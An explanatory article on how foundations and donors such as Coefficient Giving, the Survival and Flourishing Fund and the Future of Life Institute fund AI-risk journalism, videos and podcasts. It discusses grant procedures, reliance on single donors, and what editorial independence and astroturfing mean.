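# Philanthropic Funding of AI Risk Media and Questions of Independence

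## Who pays for AI risk media and what independence means

AI risk media are videos, podcasts, films, newsletters and journalism that explain or report on harms from advanced AI, up to human extinction. Some of their makers are advocates who argue that a few companies are racing to build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them, and that governments should slow the race or regulate it. Subscriptions and advertising pay for some of this work, while foundations and wealthy individuals who consider AI dangerous fund other parts.

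Their case for spending money on public understanding is political. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) makes this case for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and makes its own podcast. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue is not yet very important to them. Politicians fear public opinion, and most of all they fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. Wiblin argues that if voters cared more, and governments knew it, the US government could easily stop the AI race. The argument also assumes that talking to people about AI can make it a higher priority for them. Wiblin supports this mostly by pointing to how quickly attitudes have already changed.

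In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace philanthropy aimed at extreme AI risk back to 2000 and describe an elite-led movement concerned mainly with technical research on keeping AI systems under control. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, much of the field's attention moved to policy, and a growing number of its members took up public campaigning as a counterweight to the industry.

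### From donor to audience

Money for AI risk media often passes through several parties before it reaches the outlet or creator that makes the article or video. A donor supplies the money, and a grantmaker's staff study possible recipients and recommend who should get it. An intermediary may then take a large grant and divide it among recipients it chooses, which is called regranting. The audience may not see any of these earlier steps.

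In the autumn of 2025, NBC News revealed that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that the story's author was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays journalists and newsrooms to cover AI. Tarbell received $26 million between 2022 and 2026, of which $23.1 million, or 89 per cent, came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

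OpenAI complained to NBC about a different Tarbell funder, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. FLI's contribution was $150,000 in Manifund's figures, less than one per cent of the total, but it mattered because FLI appeared in the story. NBC added a disclosure. The complaint was an early part of a longer dispute over Tarbell.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, started as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and became fully independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* describes an adviser that makes recommendations to several legally separate payers, including a public charity, an organization that may engage in politics, and Good Ventures. An older page, Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, said grants typically went through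 a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which donors recommend gifts, and named Tuna and Moskovitz as its main source of money. One of these names on a grant therefore identifies the legal payer, but perhaps not the person whose money it was.

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are legally separate, but their leadership overlaps. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving's board of managers and, according to Good Ventures' *Governance*, the foundation's board as well. Moskovitz sits on both boards. When Coefficient Giving took its new name, it said it wanted to do more work with funders outside Good Ventures.

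Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other large individual donor. Much of his giving follows recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), so he too can appear in the records under two names. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists SFF among Tarbell's funders for 2024 and 2025. Manifund does not list SFF among the largest funders but credits Tallinn with $2.1 million, which is probably at least partly the same money.

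The Future of Life Institute (FLI) receives donations, makes grants and produces its own media. Campos and Schiff recount that it received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015, and it now lists policy work, campaigns, grantmaking, podcasts and newsletters among its activities. Tarbell is also expanding its role. It began in 2022 as a programme for early-career reporters, and in October 2026 it pledged to spend $10 million on coverage of AI by the end of 2027 through a new fund. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the fund would make grants to newsrooms.

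AI companies use intermediaries too. A week before Tarbell's pledge, OpenAI committed the same sum, $10 million, to an AI fellowship programme for newsrooms at the Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit. According to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), OpenAI is the only funder of the round, and its commitment is half cash and half credit for its own products.

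### Forms of payment

How a payment is structured affects how much say the payer could have, even where nobody tries to use it.

General support is money the recipient may spend as it likes. It gives the donor the least influence over any single piece of work, and it is the usual form of funding under the standard of the Institute for Nonprofit News, an association of nonprofit newsrooms. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* adopts that standard. The site accepts gifts for its general activities and gives donors no right to review what it publishes.

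A project grant pays for a particular piece of work or subject. The same standard allows this. Mountain State Spotlight, a newsroom in West Virginia, says in its *Editorial Independence Policy* that it may consider donations for coverage of particular topics. A donor can help decide that a subject gets covered without having a say over any story about it. Project grants vary widely in size. Tarbell's call for applications in January 2026 offered individual reporters between $1,000 and $20,000, which could pay for their time (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*). The subjects included the accountability of leading AI companies and the use of AI by governments and militaries. The first grant from Tarbell's new $10 million is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast at the US public broadcaster NPR (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI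 journalism by end of 2027*). A second NPR project gets $250,000.

Outside donors pay the salaries of some newsroom reporters. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a year with three months of training and nine months at a host outlet, on a salary of $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows. Hosts have included CBS News, *Time* and *MIT Technology Review*. Donors worried about AI adopted an existing arrangement. Report for America's *Fundraising Guidelines* describe a similar scheme, not limited to one subject, in which host newsrooms keep full control over what the reporters write and donors have no influence on it. Tarbell's donors, by contrast, pay for coverage of one subject, and several of them hold strong views on it.

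A prize comes after the work is done, so the payer cannot shape that piece, though the prospect of winning may affect what people choose to make next. The sponsor of a video segment, by contrast, pays in advance for a few minutes inside someone else's programme, often with a brief about what those minutes should contain. The presenter delivers them in a voice the audience already knows, and that voice is much of what the sponsor is buying. Tani notes that podcast hosts can charge more for advertisements they read themselves, because listeners trust them.

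Some organisations produce media in-house, without an outside outlet. FLI and 80,000 Hours make their own podcasts, and *Transformer*, a publication about AI, is a Tarbell project. In these cases the organisation that raises the money also employs the editors, so any separation between fundraising and editorial work has to be maintained within one institution.

### Four senses of "independent"

People who argue about whether a funded outlet is independent often mean different things by "independent", and evidence about one meaning is little help in judging the others.

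One sense of independence is freedom from instruction, meaning that no funder tells the outlet what to publish. Newsrooms protect it with an editorial firewall, a rule that keeps funders out of editorial decisions. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, was describing this kind of independence when he told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Coefficient Giving also told Tani that it has no involvement in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and the parent company of The Verge, who would not discuss them on the record, likewise said that fellows answer to the newsroom's own editors. These are statements by interested parties, though Tani's article contains no example that contradicts them. The firewall applies only to stories, so the funder can still decide whom to pay and whether to pay them again.

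That is why financial dependence on one funder is a separate matter. An editor who has never had a call from the foundation may still know what it likes and that the payroll depends on its money. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy*, written for a fund that supports local news, says the field needs a broad and diverse base of supporters to be sustainable, and calls for editorial independence that is both "real and perceived". By that measure Tarbell is exposed, because 89 per cent of its recorded income comes from one of its eleven funders, Coefficient Giving, which the other ten together could not replace.

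Independence can also mean having no stake in the subject, and the most obvious stake is financial. The grantmaker Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI, but gives no figures. If so, donors who pay for warnings about the industry also gain when it prospers. Conviction can be a stake too. This concerns Tani more, who advises editors to think twice about reporters paid by an outside body with an ideological point of view. Few people close to the subject are free of every tie. When Tani asked a leading thinker on media ethics about the fellowships, even that person declined to comment because of a connection to one of the organisations involved.

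Disclosing who pays tells the audience about these ties but removes none of them. The *Policies* of The Examination, a nonprofit newsroom, cover the firewall and the transparency of donations under separate headings. NBC's note about FLI gave readers more information about the story but did not change who had paid for it.

Suppose a newsletter on AI policy has three staff and a budget of $400,000, of which one foundation gives $360,000 as general support. The foundation gives no instructions, its agreement bars it from seeing drafts, and its name appears at the top of every issue. But the newsletter would close within months if the foundation stopped funding it, and if the foundation's endowment is largely in AI shares, the newsletter's main funder also has a financial stake in the subject. Suppose also that a video channel lives on small monthly payments from 8,000 viewers, so no single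 viewer could close it. Its presenter took $10,000 from a software company for a four-minute segment, let the company edit the script, and didn't tell viewers. Both outlets could defend calling themselves independent, since the channel depends far less on any one funder, while the newsletter is much freer from outside instruction and more open about its funding.

*Transformer* is a real outlet similar to the newsletter. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its primary funder, links to a list of Tarbell's other donors and declares editorial independence from all of them. Readers can quickly learn from the page who funds the outlet and that one funder provides most of the money.

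### Astroturfing

Critics of funded media sometimes go beyond calling it dependent and accuse it of astroturfing, which means presenting an organised, paid campaign as the spontaneous speech of independent people. Merriam-Webster's definition likewise requires a false impression of a grassroots movement and a concealed group that starts and controls it. The word goes back to 1985, when Lloyd Bentsen, a US senator from Texas, is said to have received a mass of letters against a bill and remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. A passage quoted by Merriam-Webster says the letters came from insurers. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, say the letters opposed a tax on alcohol, but are not sure the story is true.

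Alloing and colleagues reviewed the research on astroturfing and found no stable definition, so they proposed two scales. One measures whether the sponsor is open about its role, and the other whether the members of the public who speak are what they appear to be. Bell, the Canadian telecoms company, fails both, because it encouraged its employees to post favourable reviews of its apps and tried to hide its part in them. Friends of Glass, a "movement" of European consumers, had real supporters, but a public relations agency ran it for glass bottle makers and did not plainly say so. In a third case, it was obvious that Amazon stood to benefit from tweets against a union, but the supposed employees who posted them were fake.

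A disclosed grant to a journalist or video maker lacks astroturfing's concealed sponsor and usually its fake crowd, since a reporter with a byline doesn't pose as an unprompted citizen. But Alloing and colleagues count people who are paid to take part in a campaign as an inauthentic public even when the sponsor is disclosed. On that reading, a creator who recites a sponsor's message as a personal opinion is a borderline case even if the payment is disclosed. Hiding the payment makes it worse, and some of the scholars they review treat the unreported funding of citizens' movements as astroturfing in its own right.

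Organised speech can also be sincere. *Trend Alert* (2021) examined campaigns in the Indian general election in which organisers directed supporters to post on Twitter in favour of a political cause. The study distinguishes these campaigns from astroturfing because the support was genuine, but does not call them grassroots because they were neither spontaneous nor self-organised. Some advocacy on AI risk has the same mixed character. In one article, Wiblin alleges that someone is running bot farms to fake public enthusiasm for the AI race, while conceding that nobody knows for sure who is behind them. The same article urges readers to post their own views on AI repeatedly. Readers who do so will be expressing their own opinions at the public urging of a nonprofit.

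## How foundations and donors choose media grants

An editorial firewall still lets the funder choose its grantees, so a funder that never speaks to an editor can fill a field with people who share its views. How much this happens depends largely on who chooses the grantees and whom they have to convince.

### Coefficient Giving's procedure

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, its staff find most grantees themselves, though the funder sometimes opens a call for proposals. A video maker unknown to the staff may therefore never be considered. A staff member called the grant investigator talks to a possible grantee and, if still interested, sends a short write-up to senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator studies the proposal for one to three months, or four to six if the grant is complex or runs over several years. The investigator asks about the planned work,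 the likely obstacles and what the applicant would do with grants of different sizes, and answering takes the applicant around 20 hours. The investigator then makes the case for the grant in a longer write-up to senior leaders, who often decide within two weeks.

That decision is almost always final. The formal recommendation still goes to Good Ventures or another legal payer, which makes its own checks and could refuse, but more than 99.5 per cent of the grants that reached this point have gone ahead. In most of the exceptions, the recipient had asked to cancel or postpone.

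Despite that figure, the donors' preferences matter, most of all at the start, when staff decide whom to call. An investigator who knows that Good Ventures dislikes a kind of grant has little reason to spend three months preparing a recommendation for one.

Some senior staff can also recommend "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approval. Under an older rule, Open Philanthropy let these make up to a tenth of a programme officer's grantmaking. It still ran basic checks to identify any that could create risks for Open Philanthropy itself.

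After a grant is paid, the grantee by default writes no formal reports, and the investigator checks in perhaps every six months. When the grant nears its end, the funder investigates again, reviewing progress and the case for renewal. For an outlet that depends on general support, the renewal decision is the funder's chance to act on its opinion of the outlet's work.

The rules on personal ties are strict but mostly out of public view. Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy, according to its own summary, required investigators to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might be connected to their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. Its lawyers then decided whether the investigator had to tell the approvers about a tie, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw. Elsewhere, Open Philanthropy said it no longer wrote publicly about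 personal relationships with partner organisations.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each fund lists the vast majority of its grants in a public database, typically within a few months. Coefficient Giving withholds a few where publicity could endanger the grantee or make the work much less effective. The entries can be very short. Open Philanthropy's entry for a two-year, $3 million grant to the Center for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit whose work includes "AI-related issue promotion", is two sentences long. It gives the amount, the term and the group's field, but no reason for choosing this group over others.

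### The reputational bar

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, which together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, and that by default it would not expand into new ones soon. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, said it would set a higher bar for grants that could draw on Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth", roughly its leaders' time and energy.

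Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, thinks the underlying problem was reputation. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode co-hosted by Timothy Telleen-Lawton, he says that Moskovitz became more worried about his own reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He says that projects then had to be *obviously* unlikely to embarrass anyone, rather than just good and unlikely to do so, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

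A grant investigator may pass over a project they consider safe because its safety wouldn't be obvious to the donor. Suppose an investigator admires a satirical video series about AI companies and, having watched all of it, thinks the risk of a scandal is tiny. Someone who has seen only the titles might disagree. If the investigator can't get an hour with the donor to explain, it is sensible to drop the series and recommend a sober interview podcast instead. The satirists then miss out on the grant even though nobody objected to anything they said, and they may never learn that they were considered.

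Habryka has a stake in the matter because Lightcone lost Open Philanthropy's support for part of its work, and the hosts call the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record a separate episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end of this one.

Moskovitz had already answered this reading in 2024. In remarks that a commenter collected under *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and said he had less energy, attention, stress tolerance and political influence than capital. He also wrote that he could not know all the grantees and could not divorce himself from responsibility for them, "reputationally or otherwise". That is a fair concern for a donor, and other donors can fund what he leaves out. But in effect he concedes much of Habryka's point, because reputation is still one of his concerns and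 an odd-looking project loses its grant whichever concern decides the matter. Moskovitz declined to discuss individual decisions because, he said, any further detail would give critics more to attack.

Coefficient Giving's staff have made a broader defence, saying that they decline most of what they see for many reasons, and that outsiders who guess at the reason are usually wrong. They also say they have funded hundreds of people who disagree with them on fundamentals, including on whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. The grants database can't settle the argument because it omits the proposals the funder turned down.

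Coefficient Giving has nonetheless acknowledged part of the complaint. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that the organization sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. By October 2025, Good Ventures was open again to work on whether AI systems could have moral status, and to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case.

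The other known exclusions concerned insects, farmed shrimp and wild animals. None of these was a media programme, so the idea that the bar narrowed coverage of AI is an inference from how the bar works. The inference is plausible because someone who funds a podcast can't predict next year's guests, whereas someone who funds a laboratory study knows roughly what it will produce. If a firewall also keeps the funder from seeing episodes in advance, the funder can protect its name only by picking people who are unlikely to cause trouble, so a stricter firewall makes selection more important.

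### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several outside evaluators, called recommenders, what they would do with Tallinn's money, and shows him their answers before he commits any of it. The fund calls this the "S-process" (S for simulation).

An application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first goes to "speculators", trusted people who can approve quick grants. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses them. Under SFF's 2026 rules, only applicants who receive one of these grants are guaranteed a place in the main round, although a recommender can occasionally add others. SFF and the donor list possible recommenders, and SFF invites them. Each recommender must at least skim every eligible application.

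The recommenders then estimate how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) calls these estimates marginal utility functions. They usually slope downwards because applicants tend to spend the first money on what matters most. The first $20,000 may pay for a camera operator, and the tenth $20,000 for a nicer office. The recommenders meet, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and then revise their estimates. Software calculates which grants would result from giving each recommender different amounts of weight. Finally, the donor decides how much weight to give each recommender. In 2025, the donor could also adjust the final amounts.

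In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben assess grant applications from a video channel, a podcast and a documentary film. They score the value per dollar of the first, second and third $20,000 for each applicant.

| Applicant | Ana's scores | Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Video channel | 9, 7, 3 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Podcast | 6, 4, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Film | 1, 0, 0 | 8, 6, 4 |

The donor has $120,000 and first tries splitting it evenly between Ana and Ben. They take turns, each giving $20,000 to the project where it scores highest on their own list. Ana funds the channel twice (scoring 9, then 7) and then the podcast, which scores 6, because a third $20,000 for the channel would score only 3. Ben spends his whole share on the film.

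The donor then reads Ana's and Ben's reasoning, finds Ana's more careful, and moves $40,000 from Ben to Ana. Ana uses it for a second instalment for the podcast and a third for the channel. Ben can now afford only one instalment for the film. Finally, the donor tries averaging their two sets of scores and allocating the whole sum according to the result.

| Applicant | Even split | More weight on Ana | Averaged scores |
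|---|---|---|---|
| Video channel | $40,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Podcast | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Film | $60,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Under the even split, the film gets the largest grant even though Ana thinks it nearly worthless. This method helps unusual projects that a committee would vote down, because a project needs only one enthusiast with a budget. When the donor trusts Ana more, the film loses two-thirds of its money, although neither recommender has changed a score and the donor has never expressed an opinion about films. Averaging the scores favours the podcast, which both recommenders quite like.

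SFF's 2025 round included an averaged recommender of this kind. SFF recommended $783,000 for the Tarbell Center, a journalism nonprofit, and $402,000 of that came from the averaged recommender. This was the averaged recommender's third-largest allocation on the published list, which suggests that Tarbell had broad support among the recommenders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, received nothing from the averaged recommender. Nearly all of its $1.6 million came from the three recommenders on the "Freedom Track", a panel SFF set up to look at concentrations of power.

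The donor's weighting can also move very large sums. SFF had expected the Freedom Track's three recommenders, one of them anonymous, to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but they directed $14 million of the $34.3 million total.

Applicants also have some influence over the curves. By default, an earlier version of the software drew a straight line from the value of the first dollar down to zero at the last dollar the applicant could use. If the first dollar scores 10 and the applicant can use $200,000, the 100,000th dollar scores 5. If the applicant had made a credible case for $400,000, that dollar would score 7.5. Asking for more could therefore bring in more money, even if the project's early plans were the same.

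Habryka helped build the S-process and is still proud of it, but he now objects to how SFF runs it. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation with Chen, he said that SFF had stopped all speculation grants to advocacy organisations in the latest round. He estimated that this held up $3 million to $10 million in total for about 25 groups. He also described a new rule that permanently bars anyone who seems to advocate violence, even in a joke told by a fictional character. This is one critic's account, from a transcript that AI software edited, and it does not include SFF's reasons. If it is accurate, the rule restricts what a writer may publish more than anything in Coefficient Giving's published procedure does, even though it would be a condition of eligibility rather than an editorial instruction.

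### Smaller funds and regranting

People with small projects often try smaller funds, such as the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Both belong to EA Funds, a grantmaking platform of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Donors pay into a fund, and a small group of fund managers decides where the money goes. Manifund, the nonprofit where Austin Chen works, instead gives named individuals, called regrantors, their own budgets to give away. Regrantors post their reasons publicly on its site.

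These routes differ most in speed. A full S-process round takes six to eight months, although most organisations that win a speculation grant receive the money within a month. At Coefficient Giving, an ordinary grant to a US nonprofit takes roughly two to four months from the start of the investigation, including a median of 22 days for payment in 2024. A regrantor can approve a grant without waiting for a committee. A six-month wait can prevent someone from making a film about a bill now before a legislature.

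Explaining grants publicly takes funders a lot of time. The fund managers at EA Funds once wrote reports that explained why they had made each grant. *EA Funds has a public grants database* describes those reports as excellent but time-consuming, and introduces a database that lists the fund, the recipient, the amount and a summary of the project. SFF takes the unusual step of publishing how much each panel recommended for each applicant, but it doesn't publish the arguments. On Manifund, outsiders can read a named person's reasons for liking a project and dispute them.

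The small funds also treat conflicts of interest differently from Coefficient Giving. *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, notes that the fund's managers expect to fund many people they already know. It therefore asks few of them to withdraw and tries to compensate by disclosing ties widely when the fund recommends a grant. In an earlier SFF round, recommenders with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but could not fund it or otherwise join the discussion. Their colleagues could still support it.

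The field is so small that the people who know whether a new AI podcast is any good may well be friends of the host. If they all withdraw, the decision falls to people who know less about the work, but if they disclose the friendship and stay, readers have to judge how much it influenced the decision. A regrantor acting alone has no panel to take over the decision, so it is more important that the written reasons are candid.

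### Reliance on one large donor

Coefficient Giving says that it and Good Ventures supply a "concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety, and that other funders could correct its blind spots. As an example, it says it was slow to see that AI progress was making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a separate fund had been paying for some of that research. A similar mistake about media, such as a belief that short videos never persuade anyone, could last for years if nobody else had enough money to test it.

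Dependence also affects people who have no disagreement with the donor. In the 2024 discussion, Moskovitz accepted, based on what Habryka told him, that his decisions had had a chilling effect, and said he had not intended one. Applicants who saw some areas lose funding could reasonably wonder whether theirs might be next and adjust their proposals.

A lost funder can be hard to replace. After Good Ventures changed course, Open Philanthropy recommended a $582,000 "exit grant" to cover about one year of operations at FABRIC, a nonprofit it had supported as part of its work on catastrophic risks. SFF's 2025 round recommended $85,000 for FABRIC, of which $75,000 depended on other donors also giving.

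Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. If a group keeps to this limit, a dollar from another donor can allow it to accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures. The Tarbell Center is far from that position. SFF has also tried to encourage grantees to diversify their funding, using matching pledges that it pays only as outside donations arrive. Up to $200,000 of its 2025 recommendation for Tarbell was a matching pledge.

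More donors are now funding AI safety. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes a major change of direction at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker Berger leads, as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders had planned. By October 2025, Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors to AI safety. Having more donors spreads the financial risk but diversifies judgement less, because 20 donors who take advice from the same staff may hear about the same podcasts. Coefficient Giving says it tailors its suggestions to each donor and mostly avoids pooling their money.

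The largest new source of money in 2026 may be employees of the AI company Anthropic who can now sell some of their shares. Chen had heard a rumour of perhaps $100 million in 2026 and a hundred times as much in 2027, and Habryka thought $10 billion plausible. These are guesses, and Habryka expected much of the money to stay in bank accounts at first. Makers of AI risk media who took this money would be covering a company in which their donors have a stake.

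Chen's impression is that most of these employees plan to give through Longview Philanthropy, an adviser that works independently of Coefficient Giving. A creator turned down by one adviser could then approach the other. Habryka is sceptical because he thinks Longview can recommend only grants that look credible to a busy donor at a glance. He has a very similar complaint about Good Ventures. He wants to offer donors a new version of the S-process with quarterly rounds, in which recommenders could specialise and each donor could see the resulting grants before paying. His target for the first round was about $10 million.

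## Grants to video channels, podcasts and films

Open Philanthropy has reported paying about $12.7 million to four makers of online video, with the earliest payment in late 2021. A little over a fifth went to Rational Animations, the only one whose grant descriptions mention AI. The other three agreed to make videos about effective altruism or humanity's long-run future, subjects that can include AI but often don't. Estimates of the funder's total spending on AI risk media can therefore differ widely, depending on how much of the other three makers' funding they include.

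Most of the $12.7 million came from a programme that tries to increase the number of people working on global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics and AI. Wiblin's case for public campaigning had a different aim, which was to make voters care more about AI. A funder looking for recruits can be satisfied with a video if fifty of its million viewers change careers, even if the rest forget it.

### Rational Animations

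Rational Animations makes animated YouTube videos about AI, reasoning and effective altruism, some from original scripts and some from existing essays and stories. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the channel totalling $285,000 in November 2021, after inviting applications for outreach projects, and $1 million more in May 2023. Both times the money was for animation costs.

Two different amounts have been published for a further grant, from February 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs* lists €2,740,000, about $2.98 million, over two years. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* lists half that, €1,370,000 or $1,495,355, and records a change to the amount in January 2025 without giving a reason. With the later figure, the listed grants total $2,780,355.

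Marcus Abramovitch, one of Manifund's regrantors, arrived at almost the same sum in 2025 when he compared the costs of AI safety channels in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* He counted $2.785 million in grants to Rational Animations from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. He then added about 10 per cent for donors he could not trace, which made roughly $3.5 million. Rational Animations later told him that it had received more grants, which brought the total to $4,395,132.

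His careful estimate from public records was therefore about a fifth too low, even for a channel whose main funder publishes its grants. About $1.2 million of the confirmed total came from neither Open Philanthropy's listed grants nor FTX, and Abramovitch does not name the donors. Open Philanthropy supplied about 63 per cent of the total, a smaller share than it supplies to the Tarbell Center, but the channel would still struggle to replace that money.

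Writing costs much less than animation. In *Rational Animations is looking for an AI safety scriptwriter*, a 2023 job advert, the channel offered writers $50 to $150 an hour, with a limit of ten hours a week at the top rate, so a new writer on that rate would earn at most $1,500 a week. The channel had two consistently active writers at the time, only one of whom wrote about AI safety. It also wanted someone to run its online spaces and manage two artists and a moderator, at $25 to $50 an hour.

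The advert appeared within months of the $1 million grant and says AI safety was becoming the channel's highest priority. It also describes the videos as a way to bring viewers to the channel's server on the chat platform Discord, where staff would help the most interested to study AI safety and keep at it. This closely matches the community-building purpose in Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions. The timing doesn't show that the grant caused the change of priority, since interest in AI was rising generally in 2023.

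The channel's head writer, who posts as Writer, says that scripts and storyboards go through several rounds of feedback, and mentions no donor among the reviewers. When the channel adapts someone's work, the original author may check the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, reviewed the script that Arthur Frost adapted from Yudkowsky's story, according to the announcement of *That Alien Message*. The channel has also paid strangers to criticise its drafts. In *RA Bounty* it offered $500 for comments that led it to rewrite at least two episodes of a comedy about AI going wrong, and $100 for comments that led to smaller improvements.

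Mistakes still get into scripts. Writer conceded much later that critics of a technical claim in one script seemed broadly right, and called the claim an honest mistake. The script's main author still disagreed.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants governments to act on the risk of human extinction from AI, supported a video from May 2025 and helped write it. According to the announcement, *RA x ControlAI video*, Frost and Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, adapted the script from a text called *The Compendium*. ControlAI then gave "extensive feedback and rounds of iteration". The announcement does not include a price.

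The narrator argues that AI systems will probably become much more capable than all of humanity combined, and that people do not know how to control such systems. At the end he thanks ControlAI for making the video possible and asks viewers to visit its website and join its movement. The narration does not mention that ControlAI's chief executive worked on the script. If independence means freedom from instruction, this video was much less independent than those funded by Open Philanthropy's grants, although Open Philanthropy probably gave far more money.

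The narrator adds that the subject has always been important to the channel, as its earlier videos show, so ControlAI did not have to change anyone's mind to get the script it wanted. When a commenter objected to the ending, Writer agreed that general advice would have been more likely to "stand the test of time", because it would not have depended on one organisation's reputation.

### Kurzgesagt and paid collaborations

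Kurzgesagt, a German design studio with one of the largest educational channels on YouTube, received more from Open Philanthropy than Rational Animations did, but for work less closely connected to AI. Open Philanthropy first funded the studio through a two-year contract in December 2021 for €2,413,800, about $2.65 million. According to Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation*, the contract would fund videos "relevant to effective altruism and improving humanity's long-run future", and Kurzgesagt also intended to translate existing videos into several languages.

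The second contract, in March 2022, was for €2,658,344 (about $2.98 million) and covered short videos for platforms such as TikTok. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Short-form Video Content* specifies that only "some" of these would deal with effective altruism or the long-run future. Open Philanthropy was therefore helping a popular studio reach people on new platforms, where much of its content could be about other subjects. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a third contract, for €1.6 million (about $1.7 million), again for videos on its preferred topics. The three contracts total about $7.3 million.

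None of these descriptions mentions AI or names a video. Kurzgesagt credits Open Philanthropy as the sponsor of one video, *The Last Human on Earth*, which is about the far future and the dangers of short-term thinking. The studio attributes the sponsorship to a shared interest in what that future might look like. Critics have argued over whether Kurzgesagt's funders influence its views, but the documents don't show that the whole $7.3 million paid for warnings about AI.

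Open Philanthropy paid Kurzgesagt under contractor agreements, not grants. A contract usually buys a specific piece of work, so the payer can more easily say what it wants than with a grant, which supports the recipient's own project. Open Philanthropy wrote that it typically did not publish pages for contractor agreements but made an exception here. Its grants database may therefore omit other contracts with video creators, and a creator's absence from it is weak evidence that the creator took no money from Open Philanthropy.

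Kurzgesagt openly sells sponsorship. Its *Let's create together!* offers sponsor credit to those who cover a video's production costs, and lists the European Union, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Templeton Foundation among the studio's partners. The Gates Foundation also gave the studio a grant in 2025, and with this many funders it can lose one and keep operating.

In January 2022 Should We Studio won $2,320,000 over two years to make animated introductions to effective altruism, according to Open Philanthropy's *Should We Studio — Video Production*. Less than two years later Open Philanthropy recommended a final $245,000, which Longterm Wiki's *Should We Studio — Video Production (2023)* lists as an "exit grant". The fourth recipient, Gaëtan Selle, who makes videos in French, had a $50,000 contract for work on longtermism, the view that people should give great weight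 to the interests of future generations.

ControlAI has paid for individual videos on established channels. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). A single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. The article does not report how much ControlAI paid for either.

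Hank Green, the YouTube presenter behind *SciShow*, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us, but that he takes the other views seriously and wanted to expose his viewers to a variety of opinions. ControlAI had paid for an episode of his programme without getting his agreement on its central claim. He felt free to tell a reporter so, but viewers could not have learned his opinion from the episode itself.

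### Robert Miles and *AI in Context*

Robert Miles has made videos about AI safety for about ten years, and nearly everyone Abramovitch asked about AI safety communicators thought of him first. Miles received about $300,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund over three years. Abramovitch took that figure from the Donations List Website, a public compilation of donations, and was still waiting for Miles to confirm it.

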